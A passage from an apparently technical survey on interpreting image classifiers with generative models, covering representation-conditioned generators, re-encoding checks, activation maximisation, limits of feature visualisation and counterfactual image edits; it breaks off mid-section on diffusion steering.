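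The researchers concluded that robust networks keep more information about the image in their logits. This is plausible, but a generator can only show what it has learned to decode. The standard network's logits may hold some of the same details in a form that is harder to decode.

One of their experiments shows that the logits carry information that cannot affect the classifier's decision. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies all the exponentials in the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Yet when the researchers shifted the robust network's logits in this way, the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions changed. They then brightened real photographs and found that the logits shifted systematically, so the overall level of the logits carries information about brightness.

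Reconstructions of misclassified photographs looked about as faithful as those of correctly classified ones. This suggested to the researchers that the network had represented the objects adequately but drawn the boundary between classes in the wrong place.

### Backbones, projectors and backgrounds

Bordes and colleagues applied diffusion models to this problem with their representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM). They mainly wanted to understand self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled photographs. Such a network learns to give similar representations to different versions of the same photograph, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one. During training, a small network called the projector sits on top of the main network, the backbone. Users normally discard the projector afterwards because the backbone's representation works better for classification.

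The samples helped to explain why. When the researchers conditioned on the backbone's 2,048 numbers, the samples hardly varied, and even the pose and size of an animal stayed the same. When they conditioned on the projector's output, the samples varied much more. They also altered a photograph before encoding it. The backbone's samples changed with the photograph's scale, background colour and conversion to greyscale, while the projector's samples changed only with scale. Training had therefore made the projector insensitive to some changes that still affected the backbone, though many people had assumed that the backbone was insensitive to them too. Consistent with the samples, linear probes classified ImageNet about ten percentage points better from the backbone than from the projector.

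The representation from a ResNet-50 trained on labels constrained the generated images much less. Its samples had varied backgrounds, while samples from self-supervised networks reproduced the original background in some detail. The researchers also made adversarial changes to a photograph of a dog. Even when people could not see the changes, the generator produced lions from the label-trained network's representation, which showed that the representation had changed. It kept producing dogs from the self-supervised networks' representations until the changes became visible to people.

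Missing detail is harder to interpret. An RCDM trained on ImageNet failed to reproduce the colour-coded street maps of the Cityscapes dataset from the representations of Dino, a self-supervised network also trained only on ImageNet. Bordes and colleagues then kept the same frozen Dino and trained a new generator on the street maps. It reproduced them almost exactly, so the representation had contained the information that the first generator failed to draw. When a generator recovers a detail that its prior makes unlikely, this is good evidence that the classifier retained it. But if a detail varies or disappears, the cause may only be a limit of the generator.

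### The re-encoding check

The diffusion loss does not measure whether a finished image has the intended representation. The GAN's discriminator scores how well an image matches the logits, but it has to learn how to judge this, because Teterwak and colleagues never ran the classifier on generated images during training. The *re-encoding check* measures the match directly by passing the generated image back through the classifier and comparing the new representation or output with the intended one.

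Teterwak and colleagues ran both classifiers on reconstructions of 500 images from 50 classes. For photographs that each network had labelled correctly, the robust network gave the reconstruction the same label only 54% of the time, and the standard network 49.3%. So about half of these reconstructions, many of which look convincing to a person, had lost something the classifier needed or gained something that misled it.

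Bordes and colleagues used a ranking instead. They encoded each sample, sorted the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by their distance from it in the classifier's representation, and recorded the rank of the original photograph. The average rank was 1.00 for two self-supervised networks, 1.01 and 1.16 for two others, and 5.65 for the network trained on labels. They suggest that training on labels packs photographs of one class closely together, so a small error is enough to change which photograph is nearest. If so, the worse rank partly reflects how that network arranges its representations, and the generator's samples may be no farther from the original photographs than they were for the other networks.

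Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) were more critical of RCDM in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*. They found that its images looked plausible but had features far from the target. The two findings are compatible because, with 50,000 photographs spread over a space of 2,048 dimensions, a sample can be closer to its original than to any other photograph and still be far from it.

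Their own method makes the comparison during generation, using Stable Diffusion, an existing text-to-image model, with no additional training. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean image x̂ from the current noisy one, encodes x̂ with the network under study, Φ, and uses the gradient of ‖Φ(x̂) − a‖², the squared distance from the target encoding a, to correct the next step. It repeats each of the first five steps 1,000 times, because they determine the layout, and keeps the image that came closest to the target. This is slow, but the same program works for any network. Searching directly for a match does not guarantee a sensible picture. The researchers show one result that lacks a rocking chair central to the original, and another with a wolf whose anatomy is broken.

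Even a perfect score on the re-encoding check shows only that the picture contains enough for the classifier to compute the intended representation. The picture may also contain many details that the generator added and the classifier ignores.

### FeatInv and the cross-model test

Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) report the most informative numbers on this problem in *FeatInv*. They attached a ControlNet, which gives an existing diffusion model a new input, to MiniSD, a small version of Stable Diffusion. The original model stays frozen, and the ControlNet adds trainable copies of some of its blocks. The copies receive the new input, and the original model adds their outputs to its own. The layers connecting the copies to the original model start at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like the original and changes only as training proceeds.

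The condition was the last grid of features before the classifier averages over positions. For ResNet-50, this is a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Neukirch and colleagues enlarged the grid to 32 by 32 and used a small convolutional network to convert it to a form the diffusion model could accept. The text prompt was always the same and specified only a detailed, high-quality image. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors, and each classifier needed its own ControlNet.

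They compared this with a *pooled* condition, in which they averaged the features over all positions and copied the average into every cell. For each condition they generated 10,000 images, each from the features of one ImageNet validation photograph, and ran the re-encoding check. In the table, a top-1 match means the class that the classifier ranked first for the photograph also ranked first for the generated image. A top-5 match means it ranked among the first five. Cosine similarity compares the two sets of features and is 1 when they point in the same direction.

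| Classifier | Condition | Top-1 match | Top-5 match | Cosine similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | full grid | 63% | 87% | 0.40 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | full grid | 76% | 94% | 0.61 | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | full grid | 81% | 95% | 0.57 | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | pooled | 22% | 47% | 0.09 | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | pooled | 18% | 42% | 0.18 | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | pooled | 23% | 47% | 0.14 | 36.2 |

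ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50, and SwinV2 is a vision transformer. Their reconstructions from the full grid resembled the originals in content, layout and often colour. ResNet-50's reconstructions had the right layout but were less accurate in colour and texture. Images generated from the pooled condition sometimes showed the right kind of object but seldom reproduced the composition.

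Both rates, 63% and 22%, fall short of 100% because the generator failed to produce images that fit its condition. Information lost when ResNet-50 averages over positions cannot explain the drop between them, because the classification head uses only the averaged features. Those features determine the logits, so any image that reproduced them exactly would get the same label. The drop shows that this ControlNet follows a full grid much better than a single repeated vector. Bordes and colleagues, who trained their whole generator for the task, reported much closer matches from vectors of the same kind.

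Neukirch and colleagues also gave the images generated from one classifier's features to the other two classifiers. This table shows how often the top prediction for the generated image matched the top prediction for the original photograph.

| Images made from the features of | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

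Images made from ResNet-50's features match about as often under SwinV2 (65%) as under ResNet-50 (63%). Under ResNet-50, images made from SwinV2's features match even more often (77%) than those made from its own. Some rows are higher overall because some features are easier to decode, and some columns are higher because some classifiers are more reliable. After subtracting these differences, a classifier's advantage on images made from its own features averages less than one percentage point.

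Neukirch and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. On their reading, the three networks keep much the same features because they learned from the same photographs and labels, so SwinV2 will also recognise an image that contains the features ResNet-50 kept. This is possible, and a generator that produced images only one network could recognise would be suspect, because the images might be adversarial.

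The other interpretation is that the generative prior supplies most of what the classifiers recognise. The features may encode little more than "toucan, facing left, dark background". The diffusion model would then add the usual beak and plumage, and any competent classifier would recognise the toucan, including one that relies on details missing from ResNet-50's features.

A baseline in the same study gives this reading some support. Neukirch and colleagues asked MiniSD for images of each class by name, without any classifier features, and ResNet-50 assigned the requested class to 68% of them. When MiniSD generated images from ResNet-50's own features, the classifier gave 63% of them the same class it had predicted for the original photograph. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the original photograph may be difficult or the prediction for it wrong. Still, knowing the class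 is enough to reach a rate of this size. For SwinV2, the rates were 72% with class names and 81% with its own features.

Both readings probably hold to some degree. The layouts and colours must come from the features, since the fixed prompt specifies neither. But the match rates are weak evidence that the images show anything specific to one classifier. Photographs on which the three networks disagree would make a better test. If ResNet-50 labels a photograph a crate and SwinV2 labels it a chest, ResNet-50 should label images generated from its own features for that photograph as crates more often than SwinV2 does.

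### Conditioning on the output

A generator can also condition on the classifier's final output, such as a single logit or probability. One can then generate a picture that the classifier would call "smiling" and compare it with one that it would call "not smiling". The results are much easier to misread than those from conditioning on a representation, even though this method seems to reveal the classifier's criteria more directly.

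The two-attribute case shows why. The logit equals z1, and z2 has a correlation of 0.8 with z1. If both are normally distributed, one can write

z2 = 0.8 × z1 + 0.6 × u,

where u is random and independent of z1. A generator conditioned on a logit of 2 must produce images with z1 = 2. Their average z2 is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. At a logit of −2, the average z2 is −1.6. A viewer who compares the two sets sees z2 change by 3.2 on average, almost as much as z1, although the classifier ignores z2. If z1 is the boldness of the tag and z2 is the breadth of the smile, the obvious conclusion is that the classifier looks at smiles.

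Improving the generator would not remove this error, because 1.6 is the correct average given the data. The re-encoding check would not reveal it either, because every sample has z1 = 2 and so produces a logit of exactly 2, whatever its z2.

Conditioning on an earlier layer that outputs a = (z1, z2) gives a different result. For an unusual photograph with a = (2, −1), every sample has z2 = −1, even though z2 averages 1.6 for such a bold tag. The samples correctly show that the layer retained z2, but they don't show whether the logit uses it.

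Vercheval and Pižurica (2021), in *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals*, encountered this ambiguity. They trained a variational autoencoder, which encodes a photograph as a random code and decodes it again, on celebrity faces together with a sex classifier's probabilities for each face. To edit a photograph, they encoded it, changed the probability given to the model and decoded the result. At first this changed the classifier's decision on only 13.9% of photographs. Their model has several layers of codes, from coarse to fine, and the fine codes described the original photograph so precisely that changing the probability had little effect. Reducing the influence of the fine codes raised the flip rate to 71.4% and then 96.1%, and using only the coarsest code raised it to 100%. Each of these steps also let the generator invent more of the picture.

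Some of the faces edited towards "female" smiled more, which Vercheval and Pižurica describe as a bias of the classifier. They may be right, but if women smile more often than men in the training photographs, a generator conditioned on the classifier's output will add smiles even when the classifier ignores them. To decide between these explanations, one has to change only the smile and see whether the classifier's probability changes.

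The requested output may also differ from what the classifier returns. In *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024) conditioned a GAN on the highest probability that a digit classifier assigned to any class, a rough measure of its confidence. Lowering the requested confidence produced digits with odd shapes, noise and blur. When classified, images requested at a confidence of 1 mostly scored close to 1, but those requested at 0.7 had widely scattered scores. Requested and measured confidence were correlated but often quite different. During training, the discriminator received each generated image with its requested confidence, and nothing penalised the generator when the classifier's actual confidence differed. The researchers suggest adding such a penalty.

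### Decoding an edited representation

Researchers can also change part of a representation and decode the result. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's features for the indigo bunting, a songbird, into three components. They reduced one component at a time to a quarter of its strength, then generated images from the original and altered features using the same starting noise. The pixels that changed most were in the sky, the bird's head and breast, or the branches and leaves, depending on the component. Reducing components worked better than amplifying them, perhaps because amplified features are larger than any the generator was trained on.

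Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) did this with less computation in *Linking in Style*. They fitted a linear regression from a classifier's second-to-last layer to the codes of StyleGAN-XL, an existing GAN that can generate images of every ImageNet class. They fitted the regression on 5,000 generated images per class, for which they knew both the GAN's code and the classifier's response. They could then raise or lower one of the classifier's units, predict the new code and see how the image changed. But a regression learns correlations. In the two-attribute case, if the classifier's layer contains only z1, the regression sets the generator's z2 to 0.8 × z1, so raising the unit for the tag would also widen the smile.

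These edits show what a direction in the representation looks like, but not whether the classifier's decision depends on it. Finding that out requires running the classifier.

Bender and colleagues built this step into a method they call Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders, or DiDAE. The method combines a frozen encoder with a diffusion decoder trained with the loss given above. The encoder is usually CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. DiDAE also uses a dictionary of directions v_k in the encoder's representation, which may come from labelled attributes, from the directions of greatest variance or from a sparse autoencoder. The classifier f under study can be a different network from the encoder.

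To edit a photograph, the method first finds the noise from which the decoder would regenerate it, given its representation a. This noise carries details that a does not determine, such as pose and texture. The method then makes one change to the representation,

a′ = a + (c′_k − c_k) v_k,

where c_k is the current strength of direction k and c′_k is the new one. Finally, it decodes a′ with the same noise. Each edit takes one addition and one run of the decoder, and needs no gradients.

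The choice of c′_k matters. An earlier version of the method, described in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), approximated the classifier by a linear probe with weights w on the encoder's representation. It moved along v_k until the probe's score had the opposite sign and the same magnitude. This requires a step of −2(w · a)/(w · v_k), which becomes very large when the probe's score barely changes along v_k. In the two-attribute case, with w = (1, 0), z1 = 2 and a direction close to (0.1, 1), the step is −40, so flipping the score would move the irrelevant attribute by forty standard deviations.

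The full version sets c′_k to its largest or smallest value in a set of real photographs. With strengths between −3 and 3, an edit along this direction changes the logit by at most about 0.6, so it rarely flips the classification. The probe now determines only which way to move and which edits to decode.

The last step is a test on the real classifier. Bender and colleagues count a flip as *verified* if f changes its decision on the decoded image and re-encoding that image shows that the strength of direction k moved the intended way. In one experiment, the classifier distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, and the researchers had selected its training images so that water jets predicted the label. For the direction corresponding to a water jet, the linear probe predicted 444 flips. The real classifier changed its decision on 109 of the decoded images, and 92 of these flips were verified.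 Another direction, labelled "hertfordshire" by an automatic naming tool, had the second-highest number of predicted flips, 309, but only 4 were verified. In a ranking based on the representation alone, it would have appeared to be one of the classifier's main criteria.

In the two-attribute case, this procedure can give the right answer where conditioning on the logit fails. If the encoder keeps both attributes and the dictionary contains the direction (0, 1), an edit along that direction changes z2 from 1 to −1 and leaves z1 at 2. A faithful decoder then produces an image with the same tag and a narrower smile, and the classifier still returns 2. The edit applies the intervention from the definition of reliance to an image.

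A flip can be credited to one feature only if the decoded image changes in no other relevant way. Verifying the flip doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires checking with the encoder that one direction's strength moved the right way, and the other strengths can change too. Bender and colleagues report that edits on ImageNet photographs often rearranged the whole scene. In those cases the classifier may have responded to any of the changes. Ruling this out would require checking that the strengths of the other directions stayed nearly constant, and that the classifier's output does not flip when the same photograph goes through the decoder unedited.

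## Images optimised to excite a unit or a class

*Activation maximisation*, also called feature visualisation, searches for an image that makes one number computed by the classifier as large as possible. This number may be a class logit or the output of one unit in a hidden layer, and the rest of the representation can take any value. The resulting image is an extreme input for that unit and may look unlike anything the classifier receives in ordinary use. The method needs no photograph, whereas a conditional generator starts from the representation of a particular photograph and samples other images that share it.

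### The search, and why it produces noise

Write s(x) for the chosen unit's activation on image x. The simplest search starts from random pixels and repeats

x ← x + ε∇s(x),

where ε is a small step size and the classifier's weights stay fixed. The gradient is the one that a saliency map displays.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, argued that synthesised images can help when photographs sorted by how strongly they excite a unit leave it unclear what the unit responds to. If an image built from scratch to excite a "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to the grass as well as the mower.

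Without further constraints, the optimised image is usually unreadable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows one that looks like coloured noise to a person but that an early ImageNet network classifies as a bell pepper. Photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, and training does little to constrain the network's response to the rest. The number of pixels also matters. If the unit or class score s is roughly linear near the image x, moving every pixel value by δ in the direction that increases s raises it by about δ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. With 150,528 values, tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A search that starts from a photograph instead of random pixels easily produces an adversarial change.

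The first remedy was to maximise s(x) − λR(x), where λR(x) penalises unnatural images, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's work. A common choice of R sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine noise. Researchers also blurred the image slightly after each step, or shifted and rotated it before each step so that only patterns that survive small movements could build up.

These rules improve local texture but not overall layout. A "bell pepper" image, for example, tends to show pieces of shiny green skin scattered around the frame. The image doesn't show whether the network learned only the skin or whether adding more patches of it is just the easiest way to raise the activation pixel by pixel. Searches from different random starts also tend to produce similar images, even for a unit that responds to several kinds of object. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016)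 therefore started the search from average images of different clusters of training photographs.

An advantage of crude rules is that they can't add details of specific objects to an image. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), images optimised for the class "llama" contained the diamond pattern of the metal fences that often appear in photographs of llamas. A general rule about smoothness contains no information about fences, so the pattern has to come from the classifier. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used the same kind of search on concept vectors. Images optimised for vectors fitted with the help of object outlines showed boats with less water and horses with less grass than images optimised for vectors fitted to whole images.

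Maximising a class logit does not guarantee that the classifier chooses that class, because other logits may rise even more. An image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" as well. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran the re-encoding check on two standard methods with hand-made rules. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to only 21% of the images from one method and 29% from the other. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues recommend maximising the log-probability of the class instead of its logit, which penalises features that excite competing classes.

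### Searching inside a generator

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the hand-made rules with a generator. They took one of Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders, which turns a representation from CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, back into an image. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted the code u that the decoder G receives, maximising

s(G(u)) − λ‖u‖.

The gradient runs from the chosen unit back through the classifier, the image and the decoder to the code. λ was kept small, at 0.005, and each entry of the code was held between zero and three times its standard deviation across real photographs, which improved the images considerably.

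The images looked far more like photographs than earlier ones did. Codes from a fully connected layer worked best, probably because each number there describes the whole image. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments. The researchers concluded that the classifier captures much more global structure than earlier visualisations had suggested.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the researchers chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a unit and how recognisable it was. The decoder was also not independent of the classifier, since it had learned to invert CaffeNet's own features. Images for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different designs, were worse. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the mismatch with the decoder, or gradients weakening as they pass through deeper networks.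 A blurrier image of a ResNet unit is therefore not evidence that the ResNet learned a vaguer concept.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Current methods mostly use diffusion models for steered generation, in which the classifier's gradients push an existing generator towards a chosen output. This does not require training a new generator for each classifier.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) uses Stable Diffusion with a sampler that adds no randomness after the initial noise, so the finished image is a fixed function of that noise and of the text conditioning at each denoising step. The method generates an image, computes a score from the classifier, passes the gradient back through every denoising step, updates the initial noise and each step's conditioning, and repeats. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them when needed.

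For a single unit, the score is its activation. A vision-language model lists the objects in the training photographs that most excite the unit, and Stable Diffusion draws each object. The search starts from the prompt whose images excite the unit most on average. In one ImageNet classifier, Augustin and colleagues found four units that each respond to a different kind of water. The images optimised for each unit excited it to an average of between 12.7 and 18.2, while none of the other three exceeded an average of 2.7 on the same images. Such differences would be hard to see in sorted photographs, which vary in many other ways. However, the starting point can bring in irrelevant objects, and removing an object that doesn't affect the activation does not improve the score.

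The same method can compare two classifiers, f and g. The score becomes

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x),

the difference between the probabilities they give to class y. In one comparison, f was a vision transformer trained to resist adversarial changes and g was a standard one. The search kept the outlines of cabbages, koalas and bears but replaced their texture with smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. In the examples shown, the robust network gave the intended class a probability between 0.66 and 0.92, and the standard network at most 0.06.

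Augustin and colleagues also compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which labels a picture by how well it matches the text of each class name. The generated images that only CLIP classified as "waffle iron" showed waffles, and those that only CLIP classified as "wooden spoon" showed spoons on wooden tables. The researchers then looked for real photographs of the same things. CLIP gave two photographs of waffles a probability of 1.00 for "waffle iron", while the other classifier gave 0.18 and 0.02. These photographs matter more than the realism of the generated images, because they show that the errors do not depend on an artefact of Stable Diffusion. The researchers also used their method to examine spurious features in ImageNet classifiers.

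*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words instead. It starts with a sentence containing blanks, which the language model BERT fills in. Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. The gradient of that score is used to adjust a set of vectors placed in front of the sentence, which influence the words BERT chooses. This signal was too weak alone, so a second loss trains BERT to repeat the words that have produced the strongest activations so far. The search takes about ten minutes per class and produces a prompt that a person can read.

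To test the prompts, Carnemolla and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many activated the target. For 15 classes with features that belong to the object, the optimised prompts averaged 87.9 successes, compared with 86.4 for the class name alone. For 15 classes with spurious features, the averages were 63.0 and 43.1. The optimised prompts added almost nothing in the first group, and their larger gain in the second is uncertain because results varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 31 and 39.

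### What a stronger prior adds

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe these searches as sampling from a combination of two models. Each step adds

ε₁ ∇ log p(y | x) + ε₂ ∇ log p(x)

and a little noise to the image. The first term comes from the classifier and the second from the generative prior. If ε₂ is zero, the search tends to find noise that excites the classifier. If ε₁ is zero, it finds typical pictures that have nothing to do with the classifier.

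Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this trade-off into an optimisation problem. Among all distributions of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to the distribution p of natural images. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

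q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where a larger β gives a higher average activation. To sample from q approximately, their method, EnergyDPS, corrects each denoising step much as Shirahama and colleagues did, but with the gradient of the activation instead of the distance to a target encoding. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is better than searching for a single maximum, which can be very unlike typical images that excite the unit. It also avoids a weakness of prompts, which can only express what words can describe.

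In the two-attribute case, a search without a prior changes z1 and leaves z2 unchanged, because the gradient points along z1 alone. Sampling from q causes the same error as conditioning on the logit. If both attributes are normally distributed, z1 averages β and z2 averages 0.8β. When z1 is the boldness of the tag and z2 is the breadth of the smile, bold tags again come with broad smiles. Changing β scales both averages by the same factor.

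It can help to search for images on which two classifiers disagree, by replacing s with z1 − z2, where z2 is the second classifier's logit. The averages become 0.2β for z1 and −0.2β for z2, so the samples have bold tags and narrow smiles. This takes a much larger β, since such portraits are rare under the prior. The images still do not show which classifier responds to which attribute, but they separate two features that a search on one classifier would leave together.

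Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 100 features of DINOv3. They adjusted it and two earlier methods to reach similar activations, and people rated its images as clearer than the others. In another experiment, they also rewarded images for matching a fixed caption. As the caption-match score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the subject of the pictures changed greatly. They present this as a warning against mixing in outside objectives. It also means that very different pictures can produce similar activations, so whatever else guides the generator determines much of what appears. They acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

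Görgün and colleagues avoid generators because it is unclear which parts of a generated picture come from the network under study. Their method, VITAL, optimises pixels to match the activations of real reference images, such as photographs of the class, instead of maximising an activation. It records how strongly the references activate each channel in several layers, then adjusts the new image until its activations in each channel, sorted by size, resemble those of the references. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of the resulting images. CLIP did so for 66.6%, close to its 69.1% on real photographs.

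This moves the problem from the generator to the reference images. If every reference portrait has a tag, an image optimised to match their activations will tend to have one too. For units in hidden layers, Görgün and colleagues reduce this effect by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so the result depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Whether visualisations and photographs activate the same units

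A visualisation is supposed to help explain how a classifier handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, therefore reasoned that an image optimised for "cat" should activate many of the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They tested this on an unmodified ImageNet classifier, Inception-V1.

They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each class's output unit, using a standard method with hand-made rules. They ran these and real photographs through the network and recorded the activations at each layer. They compared two images by the rank correlation of their activations, which is high if the same units are strongly active in both. They rescaled the correlations so that 0 was the average for photographs from different classes and 1 was the average for photographs from the same class.

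The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third, where some rise is unavoidable because the search forces the final unit to respond strongly. Differences in early layers might be harmless, since an explanatory picture does not need the fine texture of a photograph, but the low scores continued into layers that other researchers describe as detecting parts of objects.

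To check whether any unusual image would fail in the same way, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. However, the experiment covers only one network and one visualisation method, and the researchers say other networks might behave differently.

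It is unclear how images from diffusion models would score on the check. They would probably score higher because they look more like photographs, but a high score can mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check even though the unit ignores the cow, and a strong prior makes such pictures likely. VITAL's objective has the same limitation because it matches activations to those of real images, which is close to what the check measures.

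### When an extreme input is enough

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what visualisations can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function f from images to numbers between 0 and 1, and assume that the search finds the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two values, f_min and f_max. The task is to predict f(x) for a new image x. Always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. If all one knows about f is that it is a neural network, no way of interpreting the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. This remains true if f is known to be monotonic or piecewise linear.

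The proof constructs pairs of functions with the same extremes. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. One function might stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise to 1, while another rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The extremes therefore aren't enough to tell even whether the activation at x = 0.5 is nearer its minimum or its maximum.

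The images that maximise and minimise a function may not identify it, even when the function is linear and has only two inputs. Let x1 be the boldness of the tag and x2 the breadth of the smile, both between 0 and 1. The functions x1 and 1 − x2 can share a maximum at (1, 0), a bold tag without a smile, and a minimum at (0, 1), a smile without a tag. But the first depends only on the tag and the second only on the smile, so a smiling face with a bold tag, which neither image shows, scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

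Reliable prediction is possible if f is constant, or linear with a single input. If f is known to change slowly enough from image to image, one can at least tell which extreme a new image is nearer to. Few classifiers come with such guarantees. But the theorem concerns the worst case, not how often ordinary training produces misleading units, and people using visualisations do better than chance at some prediction tasks. The argument also applies to sorted photographs, because two functions can agree on their ten highest points and differ elsewhere.

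In the same work, Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They still recommend visualisation for exploring what a network represents and forming hypotheses, as long as it is used alongside real images and other methods, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They also see some promise in networks whose structure makes visualisations more reliable. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people found a unit easier to interpret when the first steps of the search followed a straighter path, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and interpretability score. A second measure of straightness, over the whole search, showed no such relationship.

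## Edits that change the classifier's decision

Unlike activation maximisation, a *counterfactual edit* starts from an ordinary photograph and usually changes it only slightly more than is needed to change the classifier's decision. If the classifier's label for a portrait changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the copyright tag becomes bolder, the two pictures are evidence that the classifier relies on the tag.

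### The smallest plausible change

Take a photograph x with a positive logit f(x). Bender and colleagues, in their work on desiderata for counterfactuals, write the task as

minimise d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M,

where x̃ is the edited image, d is a measure of distance and M is the set of plausible images. Nobody has a formula for M, so a generative model has to stand in for it. Many methods also turn the condition on f into a penalty. They minimise L(x̃, y′) + λd(x, x̃), where L is small when the classifier gives the target class y′ a high probability.

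Without M, this is a search for an adversarial change. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the logit's gradient has a magnitude of 0.01 at each of the 150,528 values, and the logit has to fall by 4. If the logit is roughly linear over short distances, changing every value by 0.0027 in the right direction is enough. That is less than the gap between two neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Redrawing a mouth changes thousands of pixels by far more, so a search for the smallest change finds the invisible change first. Requiring the edited image to be even closer to the original makes this problem worse.

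If a classifier has been trained to resist adversarial attacks, using its gradients to edit an image often produces visible, meaningful changes. But these *robust* classifiers tend to be less accurate, and people usually want an explanation of the classifier they use. Most methods therefore leave the classifier as it is and use a generator to keep the edit plausible.

### GANs trained with the classifier

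Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration trains a GAN to edit photographs for one particular classifier. The generator G takes a photograph x and a requested output α, and returns an edited photograph G(x, α). *DISSECT* (2021), which uses the method as a baseline, sets out its losses. One rewards realism, as in any GAN. Another, KL(α ‖ f(G(x, α))), measures how far the classifier's actual output on the edited image is from the requested one. The other two are

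‖x − G(x, f(x))‖₁ and ‖x − G(G(x, α), f(x))‖₁.

One loss term used in training the generator penalises any change when the requested classifier output is the one the photograph already has. Another penalises edits that the generator cannot undo when given the original output as its target. After training, raising the requested output in steps produces a series of images in which the relevant features become increasingly pronounced.

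The GAN conditioned on a digit classifier's confidence had no penalty like the KL term, and its images often missed the requested confidence. The KL term corrects this, but it does not restrict how the generator reaches the requested output. If bold tags and broad smiles appear together in the training portraits, a discriminator can learn to recognise a bold tag on a straight face as fake, so the generator does better by changing both.

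*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces *StylEx*, a system that tries to separate such changes. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN controlled by numbers called style coordinates, many of which each affect a single visible property. An encoder turns the photograph x into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from this code and the classifier's output C(x). Besides the usual losses for realism and accurate reconstruction, training penalises KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)), where x′ is the rebuilt photograph. This pushes the generator to reproduce details that affect the classifier's output. Without this penalty, a GAN trained on retinal photographs may leave out the subtle signs of disease that the classifier uses.

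A search called AttFind then tests the coordinates on photographs that the classifier does not assign to class y. It raises and lowers one coordinate at a time, generates each image, and records the change in the logit for y. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect and sets aside the photographs on which that edit had a large effect. It then repeats the search on the rest, so that it can also find coordinates that matter only for a minority of photographs. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the top coordinates controlled whether the mouth was open, the shape of the eyes, and whether the ears were pointed or floppy.

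AttFind comes close to measuring reliance as defined, because it changes one coordinate and runs the classifier. But if a single coordinate makes the tag bolder and the smile broader, AttFind will treat the two changes as one attribute. StylEx also needs a new GAN for each classifier. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) objected that this takes too much computation when explaining several large models, and that nobody had shown StylEx working on ImageNet, where different classes need different attributes.

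### Steering a diffusion model

Steering an existing diffusion model avoids training a new generator for each classifier. The usual procedure adds noise to the photograph up to an intermediate level, then shifts each denoising step towards the target class:

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) + Σ(x_t) ∇ log p(y′ | x_t) + random noise.

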